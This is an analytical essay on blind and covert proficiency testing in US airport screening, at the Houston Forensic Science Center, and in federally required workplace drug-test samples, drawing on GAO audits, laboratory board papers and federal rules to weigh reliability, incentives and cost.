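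Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, gave a Senate committee the percentage of airports that had reported no TIP results for a whole year. TSA sorts airports into five risk categories, and category X generally has the most passengers:

| Fiscal year | X (largest) | I | II | III | IV (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10.7% | 1.8% | 0% | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| 2010 | 17.9% | 8.8% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 6.9% |
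| 2011 | 14.3% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 17.9% | 8.8% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| 2013 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 20.8% | 17.9% |
| 2014 | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 15.2% | 18.6% |

The worst year overall was 2013, when nearly 14 per cent of airports, or about 60, reported no results. By then, non-reporting had shifted from the largest airports to the smallest. The percentages for category X fit a group of 28 airports, so 17.9 per cent would be five of the country's busiest airports. The table also understates how many results are missing, because it counts an airport as having reported even if it sent only one month's results.

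TSA officials traced most of the missing data to new X-ray machines that airports installed between 2009 and 2012. The TIP software did not work properly on them, so TSA switched it off for an extended period, during which nobody tested the screeners who used those machines. Older machines could run TIP but could not upload results automatically, and some airports never uploaded them by hand. A few airports had no data to report because they had only seasonal flights or no longer had any, though TSA could not tell GAO how many. TSA had no routine for checking which airports had reported. It had put a plan to install automatic uploading on hold while it reviewed its computer security, after hackers broke into the computers of the government's personnel office.

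The tests were still useful locally. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted used TIP results to decide who needed more training, and TSA policy required retraining for anyone who fell below a target in a given month. But if American screeners saw as many projections as the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study, each monthly score was based on only about 58 images. By the Spearman–Brown formula, such a score has a reliability between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the level the researchers recommend for decisions about individuals.

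A written policy had not fixed the reporting problem, but a monthly list and follow-up e-mails turned out to be an easy fix. In October 2016, TSA issued a new directive and handbook, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). Headquarters also began sending each region a monthly list of airports with missing data, and regional staff e-mailed those airports to ask why. Of the four airports on one region's October list, three later supplied their results, and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any.

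GAO had also recommended that TSA look for national trends in the data. In July 2017, after analysing several months of results, TSA replied that TIP was effective at keeping screeners vigilant but could not help design training, because the software adds images of threats to X-rays of passengers' bags at random. TSA said it would rely on intelligence, covert tests and special image-reading sessions instead. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation.

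The argument from randomness is weak. Random placement makes one screener's score noisy, but across hundreds of airports the easy and hard bags should average out. If screeners across the country missed twice as many knives as guns, TSA would have learned something about how well they detect knives, or at least its images of knives. Even for scoring individual screeners, Hofer and Schwaninger had recommended aggregating data into a large enough sample and considering factors such as the angle of the object and the complexity of the bag. TSA's claim about vigilance is plausible, since more frequent targets reduce the prevalence effect. But TIP results alone cannot prove it, because they include no comparison with screeners who work without TIP.

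### Covert tests that screeners could recognise

TSA decided to rely more on covert tests even though it already had reason to doubt them. Since 2007, its staff had run a programme in which local volunteers carried knives, guns or imitation bombs through checkpoints about 6,500 times a year. Some airports did so much better than others on the same tests that officials became suspicious. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. The earlier pass rates had probably been too high, because the contractor's results differed at most of these airports and TSA officials told GAO that screeners had done worse against the contractor's testers.

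The most likely reason is that screeners knew who was testing them. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers their screeners would not recognise. A smaller airport had used new recruits, the National Guard and staff from other federal agencies as testers. Where the same few dozen people work together every day, strangers are hard to find for the job, and screeners quickly hear about the first test once it is over.

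The gap narrowed when TSA told its airport security directors about the contractor's results and kept the contractor on for another six months. Officials credited better communication, but the directors also knew by then that someone else was checking their figures, which may have mattered at least as much.

In 2016 TSA replaced the programme. Local staff still tested their own airports, but new rules barred them from recruiting testers who worked there. Teams from headquarters repeated some of the tests around the country so that TSA could compare the results.

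Three years later, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reported that the comparison had revealed the same problem again. The analysis covered about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each six-month period, checkpoint screeners caught a larger share of the items carried by local testers than of those carried by headquarters teams, and the difference exceeded TSA's own limit for trustworthy results. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within the limit.

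GAO's auditors also watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every test that local staff ran and failed many that the headquarters teams ran. The sample is small, but the auditors could see some of the reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as usual. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also assembled their own test bags, partly from items they had to find on their own, so some bags were easier to catch than others.

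A separate TSA office, Inspection, ran better tests. It chose airports at random from different regions and size groups, built identical threat items, and told the local director only just before the tests began. Its testers went to several checkpoints at the same time and left after one round, because nobody can stop screeners from warning each other. For one scenario, explosive devices in carry-on bags, it ran 280 tests at larger airports. A sample that size gives a national detection rate to within about six percentage points, but it is almost no use for judging any single screener.

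Even good tests did not always lead to repairs. Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses to an agency-wide process that TSA set up in 2015 to fix such problems. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of them through that process, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

The local programme also did too little testing of the most important risks. TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 ways to attack through the faster lanes for travellers it considers low-risk. Only one of the 30 test scenarios that local and headquarters teams used in 2017 involved those lanes. Programme managers told GAO that they chose what to test mainly by professional judgement.

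When screeners failed, testers had trouble recording why. They had to attribute the result to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take a procedure seriously. The headquarters testers whom the auditors questioned said they picked one particular cause by default once they had ruled out the other two. GAO had asked TSA in 2008 to document the causes of failed covert tests.

TSA then concluded that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis. It stopped using the headquarters teams as a check in December 2018, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). TSA then went about 15 months without its main check on local results, until a replacement called Index Testing began in March 2020. Index Testing used specially trained teams, identical test items and a sample of airports chosen to represent the whole country.

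By June 2019, the DHS Office of Inspector General had run four rounds of covert tests since 2014 and was still finding problems, according to its *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019). Its investigators did not work for TSA, so they had no stake in whether the screeners passed.

### Cost, software and incentives

Officials blamed software for most of the gaps in the TIP data. That explanation is credible but incomplete, because TSA accepted machines on which the tests did not work and then left the tests off. Software also does not explain why some airports with working tests did not send in the results. The simplest explanation for those gaps is that nobody at headquarters was checking.

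Cost is cited less often than one might expect. The clearest case concerns the quality of local covert tests. The programme's manager agreed that TSA needed more confidence in the results, but told GAO that the office had not acted because of "resource constraints". GAO replied that some remedies would cost little, such as supplying standard test items or writing better guidance. Changing the bag would probably have cost little too.

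Staff time was a more serious constraint. Officials at eight of the ten airports GAO contacted in its earlier audit said they sometimes lacked the staff to run the checkpoints and also complete the required training. This was mainly a problem at larger airports, some of which moved training to quieter seasons. The officials were complaining about training, not tests, but federal law requires a screener who fails a covert test to stop doing the tested task until they have completed more training. Each failure therefore temporarily leaves the director of a busy airport with one fewer person for that task.

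Budget cuts don't explain the pattern either. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) describes TSA's funding for aviation security as fairly steady, at between $7.0 billion and $7.7 billion a year from 2012 to 2016. It also reports that TSA had never systematically compared the cost and effectiveness of all its security measures, so managers would have had little evidence for either defending or cutting the testing budget.

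Local directors were in charge of testing their own screeners, and they had little incentive to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A recognisable tester made the airport look safer and spared it some retraining. GAO did not accuse directors of rigging tests, and a shortage of unfamiliar testers is enough to explain much of the inflation in detection rates. Headquarters had a similar incentive, since it reported the local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance.

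TSA tried to change this. From fiscal year 2018, it judged directors partly on whether their local results came close to those of the headquarters teams, so a director could no longer gain from tests that were too easy. But the comparison was crude, because it used only the first four local tests of each scenario. A single extra miss moved that scenario's detection rate by 25 percentage points, so a conscientious director could fail by bad luck. Once TSA stopped using the headquarters teams as a check, it had nothing to compare local results with.

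### New scanners and unpaid screeners

TSA is now replacing its X-ray machines again. It had installed 1,162 computed tomography (CT) scanners at 296 airports by early July 2026, according to Afar's *TSA's New CT Scanners*, and plans to replace its remaining X-ray machines as funding allows. CT scanners produce a 3D image that the screener can rotate, and can detect explosives automatically.

It is unclear whether threat image projection (TIP) runs on checkpoint CT scanners. Screeners can rotate CT images, so airports need new libraries of three-dimensional threats. The last large change of equipment left some screeners without projections for an extended period, and this could happen again unless TSA makes working TIP software a condition of purchase. The tests may also take longer. *TSA deploys checkpoint CT at Newark as passenger numbers break records nationwide*, in Passenger Terminal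 Today, reported that officers need a few extra seconds to view and rotate each image. Four more seconds on each second look would add about 300 hours a year at an airport like the one in Buser and colleagues' study, an increase of a third.

Staff shortages became acute in early 2026, when Congress failed to approve funding for the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department. By late March, screeners had worked for 40 days without pay. Many stopped coming to work, and long queues formed at some major airports, as reported in The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Accused of Jaw-Dropping ‘National Security’ Blunder*. There is no public evidence that airports cut their tests during those weeks. Projected threats would have been easier to keep than local covert tests, since the software needs no extra staff. Covert tests take staff away from other work, and each screener who fails one is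 removed from a task when there are already too few screeners.

The inspector general's office had meanwhile carried out another round of covert tests. Investigators had raised serious concerns about screening, including whether scanners could detect threats in footwear now that passengers could keep their shoes on, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The department classified a key finding as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it. They included three members of Congress and seven people in the department, but nobody in TSA's leadership.

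Agencies have 90 days to state whether they agree with an audit and what they will do about it. Nearly five months after this audit, TSA had sent no response. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had told lawmakers that the department had already carried out all the recommendations. In a memo of 4 March, the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. Cuffari's staff had asked the department to relax the restrictions so that they could discuss the findings with TSA, but CBS News reported that the department did not answer.

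## The Houston crime laboratory: blind samples in daily casework

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public corporation that analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has sent its analysts mock cases since September 2015. The quality division runs the tests and reports directly to senior management, not to the heads of the sections it tests. The tests began in toxicology, where most cases are blood samples from drink-driving arrests, and by June 2018 they also covered firearms, illegal drugs, DNA, fingerprints, and digital and audio-visual evidence. Forensic analysts are harder to fool than airport screeners because they examine objects closely for a living. Even some American screeners recognised covert tests, because the testers always used the same bag.

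### How a mock case reaches an analyst

A mock case begins with a worksheet. Hundl and colleagues describe how a member of the quality division gets a case number from the police records system, a suspect's name and date of birth from a website that generates fake ones, and a Houston street address from an online map.

The division then prepares the evidence. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the supplier's label and seals three tubes in the kit that police officers use. For a fingerprint case, a member of staff handles a can or a crowbar. The local fingerprint database holds staff prints under five false names, so a search can produce a match. For drug cases, the division first used pure reference drugs mixed with other powders, but analysts noticed that these did not look like drugs sold in Houston. The police now supply real drugs that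 they would otherwise destroy.

Blind firearms tests need the firearms section's own managers to fire the bullets and later review the results. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, explain that whoever prepares the evidence can mark each bullet with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. The examiner cannot see the mark, but the manager can use it afterwards to check which gun fired which bullet.

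On the day of submission, the division enters the case in the police evidence system and takes the item to the police property room, where it gets an ordinary barcode. For most kinds of evidence, an officer then has to request the analysis. The division used to e-mail an officer to ask for this. Since 2017, it has used new software to submit requests in the names of officers who have agreed to this. The division tells the officer each time, because an analyst might call with a question, and an officer who had never heard of the case would reveal the test.

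The division also has to keep its fake cases out of real investigations. The fake fingerprint cases are always burglaries, car thefts or similar crimes, because the laboratory searches prints from those crimes only in the local database. Analysts compare DNA profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples before any profile goes into CODIS, the national DNA database.

That second safeguard failed at least once. According to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2025), a set of papers from March, two test profiles went into CODIS by accident. The laboratory removed them as soon as it noticed and reported that no investigation was affected. It also began labelling the electronic files of mock cases to prevent further uploads. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, the state regulator, took no further action.

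### Results to the end of 2018

By the end of 2018, the quality division had submitted 973 mock cases. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests:

| Section | Submitted | Completed | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 396 | 381 | 13 |
| Illegal drugs | 291 | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 120 | 107 | 1 |
| Fingerprint processing | 44 | 34 | 3 |
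| Firearms, blind verification | 41 | 40 | – |
| DNA and body fluids | 36 | 16 | 0 |
| Firearms | 26 | 25 | 3 |
| Digital and audio-visual | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 973 | 901 | 51 |

In the firearms section's 40 blind verifications, a second examiner repeated a comparison without seeing the first examiner's conclusion, but knew about the arrangement. Excluding these verifications leaves 861 mock cases that were meant to pass as real.

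The perfect record in toxicology is strong evidence of a low failure rate. By the rule of three, 381 tests without a failure put the upper limit on that rate at about 0.8 per cent. Firearms had only 25 tests, so its limit is about 11 per cent. The total of 901 tests therefore makes the smaller sections look better tested than they were.

"Satisfactory" also meant different things in different sections. A blood-alcohol result had to agree with the supplier's figure, within the uncertainty of the measurement. A fingerprint-processing case could pass without producing a print if the analyst had used the right techniques in the right order. This is fair to the analyst, because a touch often leaves no usable print, but it makes the test less demanding.

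Some of the most useful findings came from cases that counted as passes. In one drug case, the police had ticked a box on their form to request fingerprint work on the packaging. A supervisor and an analyst both missed the tick, and the drug analysis went ahead, which made the fingerprint work impossible. The laboratory now has a third person check for the tick. A declared test would probably not have exposed this mistake, because such tests seldom copy the paperwork of a real case.

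In another case, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to be pure cocaine. The quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

### How analysts spot a test

The 51 recognised cases show how much detail a convincing fake needs. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the division's staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. An examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

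Drug analysts recognised about one in nine of their mock cases, the highest rate of any section with more than a few dozen tests. Two analysts who sat near each other once received parts of one sample and noticed that their charts were almost identical. Supervisors now give portions of the same sample to analysts who sit further apart.

The laboratory gives analysts who spot a test a coffee-shop gift card, worth $5 in 2025. An analyst who mistakes a real case for a test pays the chief executive $1. Analysts must also explain why they suspected a case, which helps the division improve the next batch of tests.

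Analysts now seem to recognise blind samples only rarely. The division introduced a form for reporting suspected tests in July 2024. By January 2025 it had received five reports, of which two were correct. At the 2024 rate of testing, that is roughly one recognised test in 90. This figure leaves out analysts who suspect a test and take extra care over it without reporting their suspicion.

### Firearms examiners who would not commit themselves

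Firearms examiners went longer without an unsatisfactory result. Neuman and colleagues report none in the 51 mock cases that examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. No examiner matched a bullet or cartridge case to the wrong gun or ruled out the right one.

However, they often gave no definite answer. They called 225 of the 529 comparisons where the items were known to have come from the same gun or from different guns "inconclusive", or about 43 per cent. The rate was 31 per cent when the items came from the same gun and 74 per cent when they did not. (The paper's own overall figure, 40.3 per cent, includes damaged fragments in the total.)

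The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence justifies it, which was often the case. The division deliberately included poor items, such as bullets from Glock pistols, whose barrels leave few useful marks. But this scoring rule makes it hard to fail by being too cautious. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" whenever a manager could accept it would get a perfect score, while a suspect whose gun had not fired the bullet would remain under suspicion. The laboratory therefore deserves credit for publishing the inconclusive rate, which is more informative than the pass rate.

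### A faulty DNA kit

In 2025, the blind tests helped to reveal a fault in a batch of cartridges from Qiagen, a large supplier of DNA equipment. The cartridges contained a liquid with the wrong acidity, so analysts recovered little or no DNA from some samples. Houston Forensic Science Center's *May 9, 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) credit the discovery to the blind programme and to the laboratory's case reviews.

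Planted samples are well suited to finding this sort of fault because the quality division knows that a mock swab had DNA on it. If the swab yields none, that suggests a fault, whereas a real swab that yields no DNA most likely had none on it. Results from earlier mock cases also helped the laboratory narrow the problem down to one batch. It then told prosecutors in two counties which cases might need retesting.

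A break-even calculation would normally leave out such a discovery, but the discovery may have been worth more than all of that year's passes.

### What the programme costs

The cost of supplies is modest. Toxicology accounts for most of it, because the laboratory buys the blood:

| Section | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Declared tests, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | $16,000 | $122 | $16,716 | $28,901 | $1,765 |
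| Firearms | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,245 |
| Illegal drugs | $0 | $0 | $5,300 | $165 | $3,060 |
| DNA and body fluids | – | $0 | $1,840 | $0 | $8,262 |
| Fingerprints | – | $0 | $0 | $20 | $6,060 |
| Digital and audio-visual | – | – | $0 | $599 | $6,615 |
| Other supplies | – | – | $1,210 | $334 | – |
| Total | $16,000 | $122 | $25,066 | $30,019 | $28,007 |

Over the four years, the laboratory spent about $71,000 on supplies for blind tests and about $110,000 on declared tests from outside providers.

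Hundl and colleagues left out staff costs, reasoning that accreditation already requires the laboratory to check its staff's competence. This reason is weak because the laboratory met that requirement with declared tests and ran the blind tests in addition. Five members of the quality division shared the work alongside their other duties, but one person did most of it. Hundl and colleagues conclude that a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

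Later figures suggest that making the evidence is a small part of the job. Houston Forensic Science Center's *September 12, 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) report that the division submitted 4,078 mock cases in the ten years to September 2025 and spent about 5,000 hours creating the evidence, which is about 75 minutes a case, or 500 hours a year. By comparison, the laboratory's staff spent 793 hours in 2025 alone waiting in courthouses to testify. The 5,000 hours do not include the time spent submitting the cases and tracking the results.

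In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the laboratory priced one new post in the quality division at $81,000. Two such posts and $30,000 of supplies would put the cost of the blind samples at roughly $192,000 a year, about half of one per cent of the laboratory's spending. The laboratory submitted 350 mock cases in 2024. At that volume, each would cost about $550, not counting the analysis.

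Analysing the mock cases probably costs more. Peter Stout, the chief executive, estimated in January 2025 that the laboratory had about $1,500 in funding for each request it handled. At that rate, analysing 350 mock cases would cost $525,000 and bring the total to about $717,000. This total is on the high side because the $1,500 average includes rent and other overheads that the laboratory would pay anyway. For firearms cases, though, $1,500 may be too low. The laboratory has told its board that each comparison takes about a day, and the average mock firearms case involved about 11 decisions.

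Stout's usual example of a laboratory failure is George Rodriguez, who went to prison for sexual assault because of an inaccurate laboratory result and later, by Stout's account, received a $9 million settlement from the city. The programme costs $717,000 a year, so it would break even by preventing one such case every 12 or 13 years. It is not known whether the programme does this, but it is not implausible.

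### Fewer tests than planned

Once the programme was running, the quality division set itself a target: each month, every section should receive mock cases equal to 5 per cent of its average monthly output in the previous year. In 2018, this came to 71 a month. By 2025, the goal was 29 a month, or 348 a year. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the papers for a meeting in January, include the results for 2025:

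| Section | Monthly goal, 2018 | Monthly goal, 2025 | Submitted in 2025 | Analysed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 14 | 13 | 156 | 150 |
| Illegal drugs | 30 | 6 | 72 | 79 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 10 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Fingerprints, blind verification | – | 2 | 29 | 25 |
| Fingerprint processing | 3 | 2 | 24 | 19 |
| DNA and body fluids | 10 | 3 | 36 | 73 |
| Firearms | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
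| Firearms, blind verification | 1 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Digital and audio-visual | 2 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 362 | 378 |

The drop from 71 to 29 a month exaggerates how much testing declined, because the laboratory did not reach 71 in every month of 2018. At ten cases a month, the DNA division would have submitted 120 that year, but it had submitted only 36 since its part of the programme began in 2016.

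Actual submissions give a better comparison. Subtracting the known years from the ten-year total leaves about 2,500 mock cases for 2019 to 2023, or roughly 42 a month, if the laboratory counted them the same way throughout. In 2024 and 2025 it submitted about 30 a month, so testing fell by roughly 30 per cent, not 60.

The quality division's reports to the board in March 2025, January 2026 and May 2026 list the goals without explaining why they fell, and no other available document gives a reason. More than half of the drop was in the goal for illegal drugs. Another part reflects a change of method, since a smaller goal for blind verifications replaced the one for ordinary fingerprint comparisons.

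The 5 per cent rule could have lowered the goals by itself. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, also describes the target as 5 per cent of each section's output in the previous year. If the rule still applied in 2025, a goal of six drug cases a month would mean that the section had completed about 120 a month in 2024, compared with 600 a month in 2017. The section's average turnaround did rise, from seven days in 2019 to 173 in 2025, which the laboratory blames on unclear cannabis laws that make testing harder. But turnaround also depends on how many cases arrive, so the rise doesn't show whether output fell that far.

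The laboratory already had a backlog of cases while it was running more blind tests, so a backlog does not automatically mean fewer tests. Houston Forensic Science Center's *November 17, 2023 Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) put the backlog at 7,553 cases in July 2021 and about 4,000 in late 2023.

Whatever happened in Houston, a testing target based on last year's output falls after a laboratory slows down, even if nobody decides to test less. Yet a slow laboratory with inexperienced staff and impatient customers may need more tests than a fast one. A minimum number of tests per section would avoid this.

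The goal has changed little since then. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (May 2026) lists a total goal of 28 blind samples a month.

### Firearms tests that nobody finishes

In 2025, the quality division met its goal of 12 mock firearms cases, but examiners analysed only one. Monthly figures show that examiners completed none in January or February 2025, one in March 2026 and none in April 2026. From 2015 to mid-2021, they had completed about nine a year.

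The likely explanation is that mock cases wait in the same queue as real ones, because a test that jumped the queue would be easy to recognise. The firearms section took 12 to 18 months to finish a case in early 2025, and its backlog kept growing. This explanation is an inference from how blind testing works, and the laboratory has not confirmed it in its reports to the board.

A steady delay would not fully explain the figures, however. If every case took 18 months, the laboratory would have finished the tests from 2023 and 2024 in 2025, at about one a month. The mock cases must be waiting longer than that. Examiners may be taking urgent cases first. Prosecutors often ask for faster results before a trial, but a mock case has no prosecutor or trial, so it could stay near the back of the queue while newer cases pass it.

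The DNA section's results offer some indirect support. In 2025 the section cut its backlog by 73 per cent and analysed 73 mock cases, twice as many as it received. Some of those mock cases may have been waiting in the backlog. But the laboratory sometimes counts the first screening and the DNA analysis of a case separately, which could also explain the difference.

The shortage of firearms examiners will not end soon. In September 2025, the section had five experienced examiners, three of whom had to leave casework to help train four newcomers. Training takes two years, and only 72 people in Texas have the qualification. The courts have also added to the work. After they fully reopened in 2022, subpoenas from the district attorney's office were 84 per cent above their pre-pandemic level.

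Nobody cut the firearms tests, and the division meets its goal, which counts tests submitted. But the laboratory learns nothing from a test until an examiner finishes it. With one result a year, it has almost no current measure of its firearms work, though such a measure is most valuable in that section because staff are overworked and some are new. A goal for completed tests would have revealed the problem in the first quarter.

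### What accreditation requires

Accreditation protects declared tests much better than blind ones. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Quality Manual* (2025) requires every analyst to complete at least one proficiency test a year in each field they work in, and two if they analyse DNA. The manual defines a proficiency test as one that participants know about, and describes blind tests as a supplement. The laboratory must notify its accrediting body within 30 days if an analyst does not get the expected result in performance monitoring.

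*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* notes that laboratories need regular proficiency testing to gain and keep accreditation. In Texas, courts can admit some kinds of forensic evidence only if an accredited laboratory produced it. A Texas laboratory that stopped its declared tests would therefore soon be unable to produce such evidence for the courts.

The Houston Forensic Science Center could end its blind testing programme and remain accredited. When it expanded the programme, it announced that blind testing went beyond what accreditation required (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). Crime laboratories have never had an equivalent of the federal rule that once required employers to send blind samples to drug-testing laboratories.

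Declared tests alone can make a laboratory look more accurate than it is. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 in which laboratories received both declared and blind samples. They made more errors on the blind samples, including both false negatives and false positives. Equipment has improved enormously since then, so the size of that gap is little guide to how laboratories perform today, but nobody has shown that the gap has closed.

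### Why few other laboratories do this

Few crime laboratories have run blind tests and published the results, according to Neuman and colleagues. The most common objection is cost, but Houston's experience suggests that cooperation is at least as hard to obtain as money. A quality manager needs police case numbers, access to the evidence system, officers willing to lend their names, and someone who will put false fingerprints into a database. The police can refuse any of these. A laboratory that serves dozens of small police forces would also have to copy each force's packaging and paperwork.

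Small size is another obstacle. Two full-time staff are a small expense for a laboratory with more than 200 employees but a very large one for a laboratory with 15. The small laboratory would also get fewer results for its money, since 5 per cent of its cases may be only a few tests a year.

Most laboratories also have less money to spare than Houston. Stout estimated that American crime laboratories would have needed 2.3 times their actual funding in 2020 to process every request they received. A director with a year's worth of untested evidence will find it hard to justify adding blind samples to the backlog.

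A scandal can change a laboratory director's mind about blind testing. In early 2025, after allegations that one of its former DNA analysts had manipulated data, the Colorado Bureau of Investigation sent staff to Houston to learn about blind testing. The two laboratories discussed exchanging samples and data so that they could share the work of making tests.

Federal grants have become less dependable. At the end of April 2025, the US Department of Justice withdrew $811 million in grants. Most had nothing to do with forensics, but the department cancelled the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence, which had evaluated new technology and trained laboratory staff for decades. The department also opened applications late for its main grant for reducing DNA backlogs. Many laboratories pay salaries from that grant, and approval takes about a year even when applications open on time.

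The delays continued into 2026. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), from March, records Stout's January warning that slow processing of applications would affect laboratories nationwide. Houston was still spending earlier awards, including up to $760,367 for outside DNA testing. In the year to June 2025, it spent $2.2 million in federal money, about 6 per cent of its income. More than half went on the DNA backlog, and about a quarter was pandemic relief that has now ended.

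None of the grant programmes in Houston's audit is specifically for blind testing, so losing one would not end the tests directly. The danger is that managers short of front-line staff would borrow the people who run the tests, as managers in Durham County did with the people who did the reviews. There is no sign that Houston has done this. For fiscal year 2027, the laboratory asked the city for another $3.9 million, including $2.7 million just to maintain its current output.

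The Houston laboratory built its blind-testing programme without a large budget increase, which is its best reply to the objection about cost. It spent $16,000 on supplies in the first year, used existing staff, and got the guns and most of the drugs for the tests free. According to figures the laboratory showed its board, the city never raised its yearly contribution by more than 6 per cent before 2025.

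The reply is persuasive about starting a programme but less so about keeping one running, because work added to people's normal duties is the easiest to postpone. Houston also had a cooperative police force as its main customer and, by Stout's estimate, much better funding than most laboratories.

A laboratory without those advantages could still start with blood alcohol, as Houston did. A supplier certifies the correct result, the tubes all look alike, and under Houston's agreement with the police no officer has to request the analysis. Houston's first 400 tubes lasted more than a year.

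## US workplace drug testing: a legal duty to send blind samples, and its removal

Houston's blind tests are voluntary, but for 29 years a federal regulation required blind tests of the laboratories that test American transport workers for drugs. Under Part 40 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, employers of pilots, truck drivers, railway crews and other people in safety-critical jobs had to send these laboratories urine samples of known content, disguised as samples from real employees. The US Department of Transportation, which writes the regulation, cut the required number of samples twice and then ended the requirement on 1 January 2018.

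### How a blind sample reached the laboratory

An employer usually bought the sample from a manufacturer and sent it through an ordinary collection site. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the collector disguised it by filling in the usual custody form, writing made-up initials on the bottle's seal and including a second bottle, as with a real employee's sample. The collector also marked the sample as blind on the copy of the form for the medical review officer, the doctor who checks the results.

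These samples tested the laboratory as a whole rather than any one operator. A wrong result could come from a clerk who swapped two labels, a badly calibrated machine or the scientist who approved the report, so the employer could not calculate a hit rate for any of them. Most samples also tested only part of the analysis, because about 80 per cent had to contain no drug, and a laboratory that correctly found none in the quick first test did not run the slower confirmation test.

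The blind samples could also do little to keep analysts expecting drugs. Once their share had fallen to 1 per cent, they added about one positive for every 500 real samples.

But under the original 1988 rule, if a technical fault led a laboratory to find a drug in even one blank sample, it had to retest every sample it had reported positive for that drug since its last satisfactory performance test. It could also lose its certification from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which it needed to test transport workers.

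### From 10 per cent to none

The percentages came from HHS, which had issued guidelines in April 1988 for testing the federal government's own staff. The Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (1988), an interim rule from that November, applied them to private employers. The requirement then shrank in stages:

| In force from | Blind samples required | Maximum | Who had to send them |
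|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 1988 | 50% for the first 90 days, then 10% | 500 in the first 90 days, then 250 a quarter | Larger employers |
| 2 January 1990 | 3 for every 100 real samples | 100 a quarter | All employers (from 30 May 1990 for those with fewer than 2,000 covered employees) |
| 1 August 2001 | 1% | 50 a quarter for each laboratory | Employers and outside administrators with at least 2,000 covered employees |
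| 1 January 2018 | None | – | – |

The interim rule was inconsistent about what counted as a larger employer. Its introduction set the limit at 2,000 covered employees. The rule itself exempted employers that sent fewer than 1,000 samples a year, if someone else was already sending blind samples to the same laboratory.

Many employers asked the Department of Transportation to drop the duty and rely on HHS certification of laboratories. The department refused in its *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (1989), replying that blind testing "does not duplicate" certification, because it keeps laboratories alert and tests the whole process, including collection. The department also extended the duty to small employers, so that no laboratory could assume that a small customer's samples were all real. To save money, small employers could send only blank samples, or split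 one person's urine between two bottles and check whether the results agreed.

The 1 per cent rate was introduced in a complete rewrite of Part 40. More than 400 people and organisations commented on the draft, making about 4,000 suggestions (Department of Transportation, *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs*, 2000). The new blind-sample requirements took effect mid-quarter, on 1 August 2001 (Department of Transportation, 2001). The exemption for smaller employers is in the Department of Transportation's *Subpart F*, which dealt with laboratories.

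The department announced its largest reduction in blind samples, from 10 per cent to 3, in December 1989, citing cost, simplicity and advice from HHS that fewer samples would be enough. It later wrote that it had reduced the number of samples as laboratories proved their accuracy, but that cannot explain the 1989 reduction, because some employers had not yet begun testing.

### The case for removal

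In January 2017, the Department of Transportation had to add four opioid painkillers to its drug tests, because HHS had added them to its guidelines and the law required the two to match. The department proposed ending blind samples at the same time. *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017) argued that blind testing had become "redundant" because the samples had found no false positives and other checks already protected accuracy, and that the samples cost employers about $3.15 million a year.

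#### What the samples had found

In its proposal, the Department of Transportation reported no laboratory problems with false positives since the 2000 rule, and no cause for concern in the programme's whole history. Its final rule of 13 November, *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017), went further and stated that there had been no false positives in more than 25 years. Some blind samples had given unexpected results, but the department blamed the samples' manufacturers. Whoever prepares a sample can be at fault, as when Houston's quality division contaminated its own cocaine sample.

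Even the shorter record suggests that false positives were rare. The department's final cost estimate implies about 26,000 blind samples a year. If four-fifths were blank, laboratories analysed roughly 330,000 blank samples between 2001 and 2017. With no false positives reported, the rule of three implies that the true false-positive rate on blank samples was probably below 1 in 110,000, or fewer than about 60 a year across the 6.3 million tests that transport workers take. This assumes that employers sent the required samples and reported the errors they found.

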